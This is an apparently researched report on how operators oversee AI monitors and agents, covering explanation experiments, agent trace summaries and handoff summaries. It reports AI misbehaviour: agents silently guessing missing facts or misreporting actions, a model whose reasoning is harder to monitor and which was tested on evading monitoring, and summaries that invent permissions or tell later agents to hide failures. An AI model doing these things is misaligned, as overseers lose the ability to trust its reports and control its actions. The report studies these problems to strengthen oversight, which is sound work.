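A layered console shows the operator why the monitor flagged an email, while an evidence-only display leaves her to work that out. In most experiments, explanations have made people follow the AI more often whether or not it was right, although supporters of the layered console expect them to help the operator notice when the monitor is wrong. In a small experiment from 2026, however, explanations also helped people correct the AI's mistakes.

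### Early studies and an evenly matched AI

By 2020, many studies had reported that people make better decisions when an AI explains its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people it advised, often by a wide margin. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it raises their accuracy, so the improvement doesn't show that they judged the advice more carefully.

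Bansal and colleagues instead chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Explanations of reviews highlighted the most important words, and explanations of LSAT answers were short written arguments. On every task, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI did alone. But adding explanations did not significantly improve results over showing only the AI's answer and its confidence. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

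One-sided explanations may make people more likely to accept wrong advice. In a pilot with beer reviews, highlighting only the words that supported the AI's answer made people rely more on its wrong answers. The effect was weaker when the display also highlighted words for the opposite answer. A reader who sees one highlighted sentence of praise can easily stop there and miss a negative ending. Bansal and colleagues then tried showing both sides only when the AI's confidence was low, but this did not significantly improve accuracy, and it can't help when the AI is confident but wrong.

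### What the pooled results show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It uses Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

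| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
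| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The pooled result was a loss on tasks with a fixed set of options, and choosing between Allow and Block is that kind of task.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that illustrates the exception for people who were better than the AI when working alone. It used the same interface for several tasks, and the AI was right 73% of the time on two of them, fake hotel reviews and pictures of birds. People scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI on the reviews, and 81% alone and 90% with the AI on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

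Whether the AI explained its advice made no significant difference to either kind of comparison. The experiments varied a great deal and were too few to show whether explanations help on some tasks and do harm on others, so this result doesn't prove that explanations are useless.

A follow-up meta-analysis covers generative AI, the kind most likely to write a console's explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers, yielding 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

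This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). Supporters of explanations can fairly cite this result, but it is weak evidence that explanations help people catch errors, because people would also improve by agreeing more often with a stronger AI. The comparison was also exploratory, and experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage of the automated process and describe this as a sanity check.

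### Higher accuracy from more agreement

The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, distinguishes better judgement from more agreement with the AI. Its 240 participants each judged whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right on 12 of them. The plainest display showed only the AI's overall verdict. The fullest added two more verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the car's specifications, with explanations for all three.

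People followed 67.8% of the right advice with the plainest display and 77.4% with the fullest, while the share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, the formula from the first section gives the effect of switching to the fullest display:

change in accuracy = 0.096·*a* − 0.084·(1 − *a*)

At the AI's actual accuracy of 75%, this is a gain of about five percentage points. The gain falls to zero when *a* is about 0.47, and below that the fullest display would make people's decisions worse, if they behaved the same way.

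The formula counts every mistake equally, so the fullest display may be less safe than it looks, even though few firms would use a monitor that is wrong more than half the time. At 75% accuracy, switching to the fullest display would stop people from wrongly overturning 72 recommendations per 1,000 but let through 21 more AI errors. It would do net harm if letting an error through is more than about 3.4 times as harmful as overturning a correct recommendation. The index of discernment rose only from 0.31 to 0.38, so people mostly became more willing to agree.

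Most of the loss in error-catching seems to come from the separate verdicts rather than the explanations. Averaged over the displays with and without separate verdicts, explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. They also reduced the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 40.0% to 37.7%, but that drop could easily be chance. The separate verdicts had a similar effect on right advice but reduced overriding of wrong advice more, from 41.9% to 35.8%. Mishra and colleagues found no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

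When the separate verdicts agreed, showing them led people to follow right advice more often (80.0% of the time, up from 70.8%) but to override wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). Showing the verdicts made almost no difference when they disagreed. People seem to have treated agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed.

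Outside an experiment, agreement between verdicts can be evidence that they are correct, but here the same model produced all three, so one mistaken assumption could affect them all, as in the invented alert. The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiment used only eight wrong listings in which the verdicts agreed and eight in which they disagreed.

### An experiment in which explanations helped people correct the AI

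*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer explanations, again on LSAT questions. Eighty students, in four groups of 20, each answered ten questions. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, six right and four wrong. One group also read the model's explanations, another read expert explanations from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, and a third saw the probability the model gave each option.

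| What students saw | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

"Corrected" means that a student rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one from the remaining options. Accuracy here is therefore 0.6 times the second column plus 0.4 times the third.

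The AI-written explanations improved both rates, so if those rates held, they would help however often the AI was right. Students who read them were also the only group to beat the AI's own 60%.

This is the best evidence for AI-written explanations, but the sample is small. Each group gave 80 answers to the questions that the AI got wrong, and the number of corrections rose from 22 to 38. If those answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement would run from about 5 to 35 percentage points. The true uncertainty is larger, because each student gave four of the answers and every group saw the same four wrong answers from the AI. The paper also gives identical test statistics for corrections and overall accuracy, one of which may be a copying error. Even in the best group, students left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

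The paper's other task was RAVEN puzzles, in which a person works out which pattern of shapes completes a grid. Explanations did not help there. In the first puzzle study, 27 students gave an answer, then saw the AI's answer, then its explanation, and could change their minds at each step. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their average confidence, on a five-point scale, went from 3.66 to 3.61 after the AI's answer, then rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

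In the second puzzle study, 100 students worked in five groups of 20 with an AI that was right 60% of the time. They scored 24.6% without the AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% with it, and no form of extra information significantly improved scores compared with showing the AI's answer alone. Students who saw AI-written explanations corrected 16.2% of its mistakes, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities. The differences in correction rates between the groups were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

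### Whether people can check the reasoning

Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations suited the logic questions because both the questions and the explanations were in words. Students could compare each step of the argument with the passage, but to check a verbal explanation of a puzzle, they had to translate it back into shapes and positions. This fits the earlier maze experiments, where a highlighted route did more than written directions to stop people accepting wrong answers.

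But being able to check the reasoning on the page is probably not enough. Beer reviews were on the page too, and highlights did not help people judge them better. The two tasks in Cohen and colleagues' paper also used different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the puzzle explanations, and for some puzzles the researchers had to tell it how many shapes there were because it had trouble counting them. Its explanations may have been worse as well as harder to check, and the results don't separate these causes.

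Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested more directly how people check AI answers. They asked 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each person saw an AI's answer alone, with an explanation, with three web links, or with both. The answers were right half the time, and the researchers asked people not to search the web themselves.

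| What people saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People who saw only the answer agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones, probably because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. The index of discernment, which is negative when people follow wrong advice more often than right advice, was −0.33 with the answer only, −0.17 with an explanation, 0.15 with sources and 0.10 with an explanation and sources together.

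People caught 31.8% of wrong answers when they saw only the sources, and 23.1% when they also saw an explanation. When the AI was right, they were more accurate with both, so the combination would give higher overall accuracy if the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. Whether to include the explanation therefore depends on how serious the AI's errors are, as with Google DeepMind's quotations.

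Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link to a source. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. Clicking may not have caused the difference, since careful people may click more. The links were real and mostly accurate, so the result wouldn't apply to invented or irrelevant ones.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People could have spotted this error by comparing the two figures on the screen. They agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. The contradictions arose by chance on three questions, so the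 questions may account for part of the difference.

This suggests that explanations in a console could be useful even when they are wrong, as long as they make specific claims the operator can check. "The recipient has never written to us" is easy to check against the firm's correspondence, while "the recipient appears suspicious" is not. Software could run some of these checks and highlight any conflict. Kim and colleagues proposed highlighting contradictions this way but did not test it.

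### Fluent wording as a false sign of accuracy

Language models make checking harder in one respect, because they write equally well when they are wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that people may mistake polished, confident writing for reliable content. Kim and colleagues see a tension, because the qualities that make an explanation easy to follow may also lead people to accept it without checking.

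Explanations can also make people feel they have nothing left to ask. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants could write a follow-up question for the AI. When the AI was wrong and gave no sources, 65.3% wrote one after seeing only its answer, compared with 27.6% after also seeing an explanation.

Neither result isolates the effect of wording, since an explanation adds content as well as style. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) came closer to doing so in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*. They built two interfaces for investigating alerts about cyberattacks on drones, both using the same analysis. The dashboard showed the analysis in separate panels, including how much each measurement had influenced the alert. In the conversational version, people asked questions and a language model turned the analysis into prose.

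All 57 participants had some experience with AI or machine learning. They reviewed 20 alerts, six of them wrong, with the dashboard, the conversation or no explanation. The table includes the two ratios from the first section, AI reliance (correcting wrong first answers) and self-reliance (keeping right first answers).

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
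| Relative AI reliance | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Final accuracy | 62% | 74% | 71% |

The conversation and the dashboard both raised accuracy, but people who used them gave up far more of their correct first answers when the AI was wrong. With the conversation, people kept only about one in nine of those answers. People rated the conversation slightly more useful than the dashboard (4.10 against 3.90), although it led to slightly lower accuracy.

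The self-reliance scores may understate how well the dashboard worked, because they leave out people who first accepted a wrong alert and then changed their minds after reading the explanation. If each decision had two options, the figures for agreement and accuracy imply that people caught about 30% of all the AI's errors with no explanation, 30% with the dashboard and 20% with the conversation. They followed about 76% of right advice with no explanation and 93% with either version. On that reading, the dashboard improved people's judgement, and the same analysis helped less when it was put into prose.

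With only 19 people in each group, this result is only suggestive. The tests compare all three groups at once, so they don't establish that the conversation was worse than the dashboard. The p-values for agreement and self-reliance, both below 0.001, also look too small for 57 people whose scores varied this much. The groups differed in more than wording, because people using the conversation had to think of questions to ask. A better-controlled test would give everyone the same claims in the same order and vary only how polished the sentences were.

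### What people already believe

People who were sure of their answer were harder to sway. In the first puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues, students whose answer differed from the AI's switched to it 81.8% of the time at the lowest level of confidence and 35.9% at the highest. Confidence protects people from wrong advice only if it is justified. A procurement officer who recognises the auditors' address has good reason to resist a recommendation to block the email, but a manager who is sure that "nobody outside ever gets prices" will resist the right advice just as firmly.

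*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) also found that confident people were harder to persuade. Across its four experiments, an AI adviser had more success arguing for true answers than for false ones only when people already felt very confident. People with no view of their own may have little to test a persuasive argument against. If so, console designers have another reason to ask operators for their own judgement first, although the experiments did not test this.

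### Learning from feedback

Operators could learn from experience that a monitor's explanations are unreliable. Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn this. In their first experiment, 123 students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers instructed the model to argue for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, that answer was always right for some students, right half the time for others and always wrong for the rest. Students saw the correct answer after every conversation.

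In the fifth conversation, the AI always argued against the student's answer to a question the student felt unsure about. 95% of students switched to the AI's answer if it had been right in all four earlier conversations, 80% if its record was mixed, and 61% if it had been wrong in all four. About 40% would have switched by chance. Students had therefore learned something from the AI's record, but most still followed it when it had been wrong every time. Their accuracy on the fifth question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after.

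Without feedback, students learned almost nothing about whether the AI adviser was helpful. In the paper's summary of all four experiments, people who received feedback were persuaded 67% of the time by a consistently helpful AI and 21% of the time by a consistently unhelpful one. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues conclude that the AI's record made no difference. The model was told to persuade by any means, including false information, so an ordinary monitor would probably be less convincing, though an agent that an attacker had taken over might be just as convincing.

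Explanations may have helped people so little in the other experiments partly because participants got no feedback. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Mishra and colleagues told them during the task which answers were right, so a participant misled by a fluent explanation had no reason to read the next one more carefully.

Operators at a console often get little feedback on their decisions, and the feedback they do get is lopsided. If an operator blocks a legitimate email, the auditors will probably complain within a day. If she allows a leak, she may hear about it months later or not at all. She will therefore learn about wrong recommendations to block much faster than wrong recommendations to allow, though wrongly allowing an email can do more damage. Planted test cases can help provide the missing feedback, especially if the console also shows her the sentence in the explanation that should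 have made her suspicious.

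## Do summaries of an agent's work reveal its errors or hide them?

Most of the experiments described so far gave people one answer to accept or reject, sometimes with a reason. An operator who reviews an agent's finished job has to judge a trace with dozens of steps, and one bad step can spoil the result. If an agent takes 30 steps, gets each one right 99% of the time, and makes mistakes independently, about 26% of its jobs will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99³⁰), even though almost every step the operator reads is correct.

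Some of an agent's mistakes don't appear as a wrong step in its trace. The agent may fill a gap in its instructions with an assumption and never mention it. It may fail to find a fact and guess instead, or overlook a page it should have opened. To notice any of these, the operator has to think of something that is missing from the trace.

### Aquarium tickets and a missing price

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies by researchers at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that can browse the web, run code and work with files. Its trace lists the plan, describes each action and summarises groups of actions, with screenshots alongside.

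In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, as people might if they left an agent working while they did something else. One task was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. The family had two adults and two children, aged five and two. The sum is simple:

saving = 4 × (one day's tickets for the family) − (annual passes)

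An error of $5 in one child's ticket therefore changes the answer by $20.

Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Prices also varied from day to day, and the three people who spotted this each wanted a different calculation: the average, the highest price or weekend prices only. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, which has its own resident prices. Two participants realised this, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

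The other tasks went better. Only one of nine attempts to order a pizza failed. In that attempt, the trace listed three items added to the cart and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser showed only two. Five of ten attempts to collect every tuna appetiser from a recipe site failed, mostly because the agent never scrolled down to a section whose heading was already visible.

Many participants checked mainly the final answer, or opened the trace only when something in the answer looked wrong. Three had doubts about what the agent was doing but decided not to check. One of them saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and trusted it anyway. These habits are a problem for progressive disclosure, because an estimated ticket price looks like a real one, so users have no reason to open the next layer.

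### Three shorter displays

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. Participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, reviewed finished jobs and marked each answer as right, wrong or impossible to confirm. They could open the full trace at any time.

- The **flowchart** showed the agent's main actions as linked boxes.
- The **citation** display gave the answer and a brief justification in prose, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
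- The **specification** display had a checklist of requirements that the answer had to meet, followed by a list of the agent's assumptions.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that people caught | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Right answers that people accepted | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per task | 6.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 8.7 minutes |
| Average preference rank (1 is best) | 2.75 | 2.17 | 2.08 |

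The ranking of the displays is uncertain. Judging by the percentages, people caught 9, 12 and 15 wrong answers out of 23. Even if those judgements were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would overlap, running from about 22% to 59% for the flowchart and from 45% to 81% for the specification. Each display also had its own tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, so the flowchart may have had harder tasks.

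When participants accepted a wrong answer, the reason they gave most often was that the agent's process seemed reasonable. But a reasonable process can still go wrong in one step. A careful person would also look up the aquarium's prices and multiply by four, and a flowchart of those actions would look the same whether the agent found the youth price or made it up.

The specification display made gaps easier to see. One participant preferred it because it showed what the agent couldn't find, whereas the other two displays conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any". But it separated the answer from the steps that led to it, which some people found confusing. Participants went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations.

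### Faster checking, but no more errors caught

The third study combined the best-liked parts in one interface and compared it with the original trace. The new interface marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the assumptions, and linked both to highlighted passages in the trace and screenshots. Twelve new participants used each interface for four finished jobs, two with right answers and two with wrong ones, and had about five minutes per job.

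The table gives the results as Hedges' *g*, the measure used in the meta-analyses in the previous section. A *g* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| | Original trace | New interface | *g* (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per job | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
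| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

With the new interface, people who caught an error did so 41 seconds sooner, a medium effect, while those who missed one rated their confidence in the wrong answer more than a point higher. The difference in confidence is the only one in the table whose interval excludes zero, and it barely does.

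The small rise in accuracy amounts to two extra correct judgements out of 48. The paper's averages imply that people wrongly rejected two right answers with the original trace and none with the new interface, which accounts for the whole rise. They caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the new one did not help them catch more errors, which is the help an operator most needs.

The new interface may also have made people's confidence a less useful sign of missed errors. With the original trace, average confidence was 5.05 when people rightly accepted an answer and 3.64 when they missed an error. With the new interface, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82. A firm that sent its operators' least confident approvals to a second reviewer would have had a good chance of finding missed errors with the original trace, but little chance with the new interface. Each average for missed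 errors is based on only 11 cases, so a larger study might not find the same pattern.

The green ticks may explain some of the extra confidence. The researchers based the ticks on the agent's own account, so a requirement got one even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere. They could use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the interfaces.

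The three studies had small samples and tested one agent with people who knew the technology well. The researchers wrote the highlights and checklists themselves, and an AI model writing them could add its own mistakes.

### The shortcuts developers take

Software developers were among the first people to supervise agents every day. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025. Most had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do. They rarely watched an agent while it worked. They mostly reviewed its code afterwards, and to save time they relied on four shortcuts:

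- **Reading the plan instead of the work.** One developer looked only at the plan and the end result, and didn't care what the agent did in between.
- **Treating passed tests as proof.** Several found it quicker to read test results than the code itself.
- **Skimming.** Developers glanced over the agent's changes, its reasons or its closing summary for anything odd.
- **Trusting the agent on unfamiliar ground.** One released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that they "looked legit".

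Developers who rely on reading the plan can make the same mistake as those who trust a reasonable process. They often spend a long time writing the plan with the agent, but knowing it well doesn't tell them whether the agent followed it. One developer described agents that make an important technical decision, then forget it hours later and make a different one.

Test results are better evidence than the agent's summary, because ordinary software runs the tests and the agent can't pass them by claiming success. But if the agent also wrote the tests, they may repeat any misunderstanding it had of the task. One developer argued that people could stop reading the code if they took full responsibility for the tests.

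Not everyone took shortcuts. One participant approved every line of code for serious systems, because colleagues would make decisions based on his knowledge of it. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. This is fair, because developers feel they have to review everything again after each fix the agent makes. However, the interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. Most of these developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, and skimming is probably riskier on long ones.

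For large changes, one developer asks the agent to draw a diagram of how data moves through the code, then uses it to check that all the parts connect. This is a sensible way to get an overview, but the diagram may hide the agent's errors because the agent drew it.

### Who wrote the summary

A console can put three kinds of account in the same paragraph without saying which is which. For the held email, they might look like this:

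| Account | What it might contain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| System log | The time, the recipient's address, the file name and the tool the agent called | Gives no reasons, and is slow to read |
| The agent's own account | "I am sending the price list to the auditors, who need it for the bid." | May omit or misstate what the agent did and why |
| A second model's account | "The agent tried to send confidential prices to an unknown address." | Depends on the records the model received, and can add new errors |

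Only the log is independent of a model's choice of words, and even a log can have gaps. For example, some of Magentic-UI's screenshots captured a page before it had loaded. The source mattered in the pizza order, where the participant read a sentence about the cart when a picture of it would have settled the question. A console should therefore label each line with its source and use the log wherever it contains the answer.

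### Whether stated reasoning shows what drove the agent

The log rarely shows why an agent acted, so operators often turn to its stated reasoning. That reasoning can differ from how the model actually reached its answer. One developer in the interviews estimated that his agent gave the wrong reasons for its actions roughly 10% of the time, and said it sounded so confident that he couldn't tell when.

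Recent evidence suggests that stated reasoning may be getting less useful to overseers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra misbehaves, its reasoning is less likely to contain the information that would reveal this. OpenAI's system card, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

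OpenAI says that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. But *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes a passage from the system card that describes further tests in which OpenAI did nothing to influence what the model revealed.

Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says outside experts fear that other companies will copy and extend Astra's design until people can't read their models' reasoning at all. In 2025, several OpenAI researchers had already co-written a paper warning that people might not always be able to monitor models by reading their reasoning. According to Gizmodo, the paper called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

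OpenAI's tests measure whether reasoning exposes misbehaviour, which is not quite the same as whether it truthfully describes what produced an answer. Reasoning can be true and still leave out what an overseer needs. How much innocent-looking reasoning should reassure an operator depends on how often an agent's reasoning reveals misbehaviour when it occurs. If it does so 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm, innocent-looking reasoning cuts the odds of misbehaviour to a tenth of what they were. If it does so only half the time, the odds fall only by half. The text might look the same in both cases, so the operator can't tell from reading it how far to trust it.

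### When a second model writes the report

Firms can instead ask a second model to review the record and write the summary. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 71 students, most of whom had never audited an AI system. The students tried to make a shopping chatbot fail, for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without it. The AI helpers suggested prompts, flagged possible failures in the chatbot's replies and drafted the audit reports.

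The AI's help raised the average student's success rate at finding failures from 4.0% of prompts to 14.2%. But the AI also did much of the judging. It flagged 275 of the 310 replies, and on 96% of those the student recorded the same type of failure as the AI. Students submitted 150 of the AI's 160 draft reports unchanged. One student admitted that with the AI's help, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

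Agreement doesn't prove that the students were wrong to agree, and the experiment did not compare their reports with an expert's. But the students may have trusted the AI too much. Only 51 of the 310 prompts counted as successful attacks, so at least 224 of the 275 flags were on unsuccessful attempts. Some of those flags could still be right, since a chatbot can fail in a way the student wasn't aiming for, but some students complained that the AI flagged harmless replies. The helpers and the chatbot also ran on Gemini 2.5 models, so they may have shared blind spots.

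The effect extends to anyone who reads the reports later. Students rated 43% of replies as high or critical severity with the AI's help and 14% without it. Part of that increase is real, because they found more failures, but a manager comparing the two sets of reports could not tell how much. The median report also grew from 16 words to 52. Most of the longer reports were drafts that nobody had edited, but their length makes them look more carefully done.

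A second model can also be too weak to check an agent's records. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) asked small language models to score other agents' records for permissions and restrictions that those agents had made up. The models' performance ranged from slightly better than chance to worse than chance, although the labels used to grade them were imprecise.

### Summaries that agents write for other agents

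Chu's main subject is the handoff summary, which people seldom see. When a long job produces more text than a model can take in at once, the agent writes a summary, the software discards most of the earlier history, and a new instance of the model continues from the summary.

Chu gave two small open models invented office and coding tasks, each with a ledger of what the agent was allowed to do. A restriction that was not in the ledger appeared in 1.2% of the first model's summaries and 2.4% of the second's, and a false permission appeared in 0.1% and 1.3%. These rates are low, but the errors could add up over a long job. If false permissions occurred independently in 1.3% of summaries, a job with 20 summaries would have about a 23% chance of at least one.

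In one example, an employee approved a renaming and later withdrew the approval. The handoff summary recorded the approval but not the withdrawal, and the next agent went ahead with the renaming in two of four runs. When Chu replaced the false sentence with filler, the agent did not go ahead with the renaming in any run.

Across two sets of 60 runs with false permissions, the same edit reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7. Chu chose to combine the sets after seeing the results. In a later set, the drop was smaller (from 17 to 11 of 48 runs) and could be due to chance. The evidence that false restrictions change what the next agent does is even weaker. The planned test found no clear effect, and a follow-up found an effect that depended on a few tasks.

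In a separate test, Chu planted a false approval in the summary, and the next agent took the forbidden action in 53 of 142 runs. Adding the correct permissions to the summary reduced this to 42 runs, while replacing the false sentence reduced it to one. If people respond similarly, a console that shows a correct log beside a mistaken summary will undo little of the mistake's effect.

Reading the agent's earlier reasoning would have helped in this case. For 46 of 64 false restrictions in the development tasks, the agent had already suggested in its reasoning, often only as a guess, that the action might need approval. The instructions included the vague sentence "Some actions need approval." When Chu replaced it with one that explained where approval requirements come from, the share of summaries with a false restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks.

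The models in the main tests were far smaller than the ones most firms would use, and AI readers decided which statements were false. An author who checked 60 of these decisions agreed with 78%. But larger models have the problem too. Chu cites a report in which OpenAI found handoff summaries with instructions to hide failures or invent missing data. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of summaries from one model in training and 0.27% from another, and says it later reduced the rate.

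An operator may never open a handoff summary, but the agent that writes the final report may have worked from one. If the summary still included an approval that someone had withdrawn, the report could state the approval as fact. The operator could catch the error only by checking the firm's own record of approvals.

### What a summary should contain

The errors that people missed in these studies suggest what to put in front of them. The entries below are invented.

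| Part of the summary | Aquarium tickets | Held email |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements, each marked as met, contradicted or not checked | Four visits: met. Official price for each person: not checked. | Recipient on the approved list: not checked |
| Assumptions that affect the result | The family lives outside Washington State and visits on weekdays | The whole spreadsheet is meant for the recipient |
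| Information not found | Youth price, so the agent used an estimate | Any message asking for this file |
| Permissions in force | None needed | Approved on Monday, withdrawn on Tuesday |
| Links to the record | The price page and a screenshot of it | The approval record, the address search and both tabs of the spreadsheet |

The permissions should come straight from the firm's approval records, because a model's summary can leave out that a permission was withdrawn. The other entries need links that open the exact page or log entry, so that checking one takes seconds. If the agent estimated a number, the final answer should include a warning next to it, where the participants who skipped the trace would have seen it.

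Auditors need the same information across many jobs. Park and colleagues interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI systems at work. The practitioners wanted to know what the audit had covered, how it had produced each finding and whether they could reproduce a failure after a fix. A report should therefore include tests that found nothing as well as those that found a problem.

The list of assumptions is the hardest part to get right, because an agent can list only the ones it recognises. Some participants in the trace studies became suspicious when the list was short or empty. The researchers suggest having the agent try several approaches and showing the range of results. For the aquarium, one run with resident prices and another without would have produced different savings, and the family would have seen from the difference that residency mattered.

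There is no evidence yet that a summary like this would help operators catch more errors. The interface in the third trace study already had requirements, assumptions and links, and people caught the same number of errors as before. The main change proposed here is to stop ticking items supported only by the agent's own claims. Researchers could test this by showing two groups the same summaries, with ticks based on the agent's claims for one group and on independent checks for the other, and counting the errors each group catches.

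## What people approve when the console recommends an action

The operator sees the held email with the word "Block" under its explanation. She can read that word faster than anything else on the screen, and pressing the matching button closes the alert. Experiments on automated cockpit aids measured how people respond when such a prompt is wrong and what they miss when no prompt appears.

### A wrong prompt beside a correct gauge

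In *Automation*, Skitka describes a flight-simulator experiment that she and two other researchers published in 1999. Eighty students each flew eight short flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button when the map or gauges required it.

Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed on 12 of the 100 events, giving no prompt on six and a wrong instruction on the other six. The researchers had warned these students that the aid could be wrong and told them that the map and gauges were always right.

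| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Right responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Unprompted events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Right responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that students with an aid followed about 65% of its wrong instructions. They missed about 41% of the events the aid did not prompt them about, compared with 3% for students who had no aid. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions.

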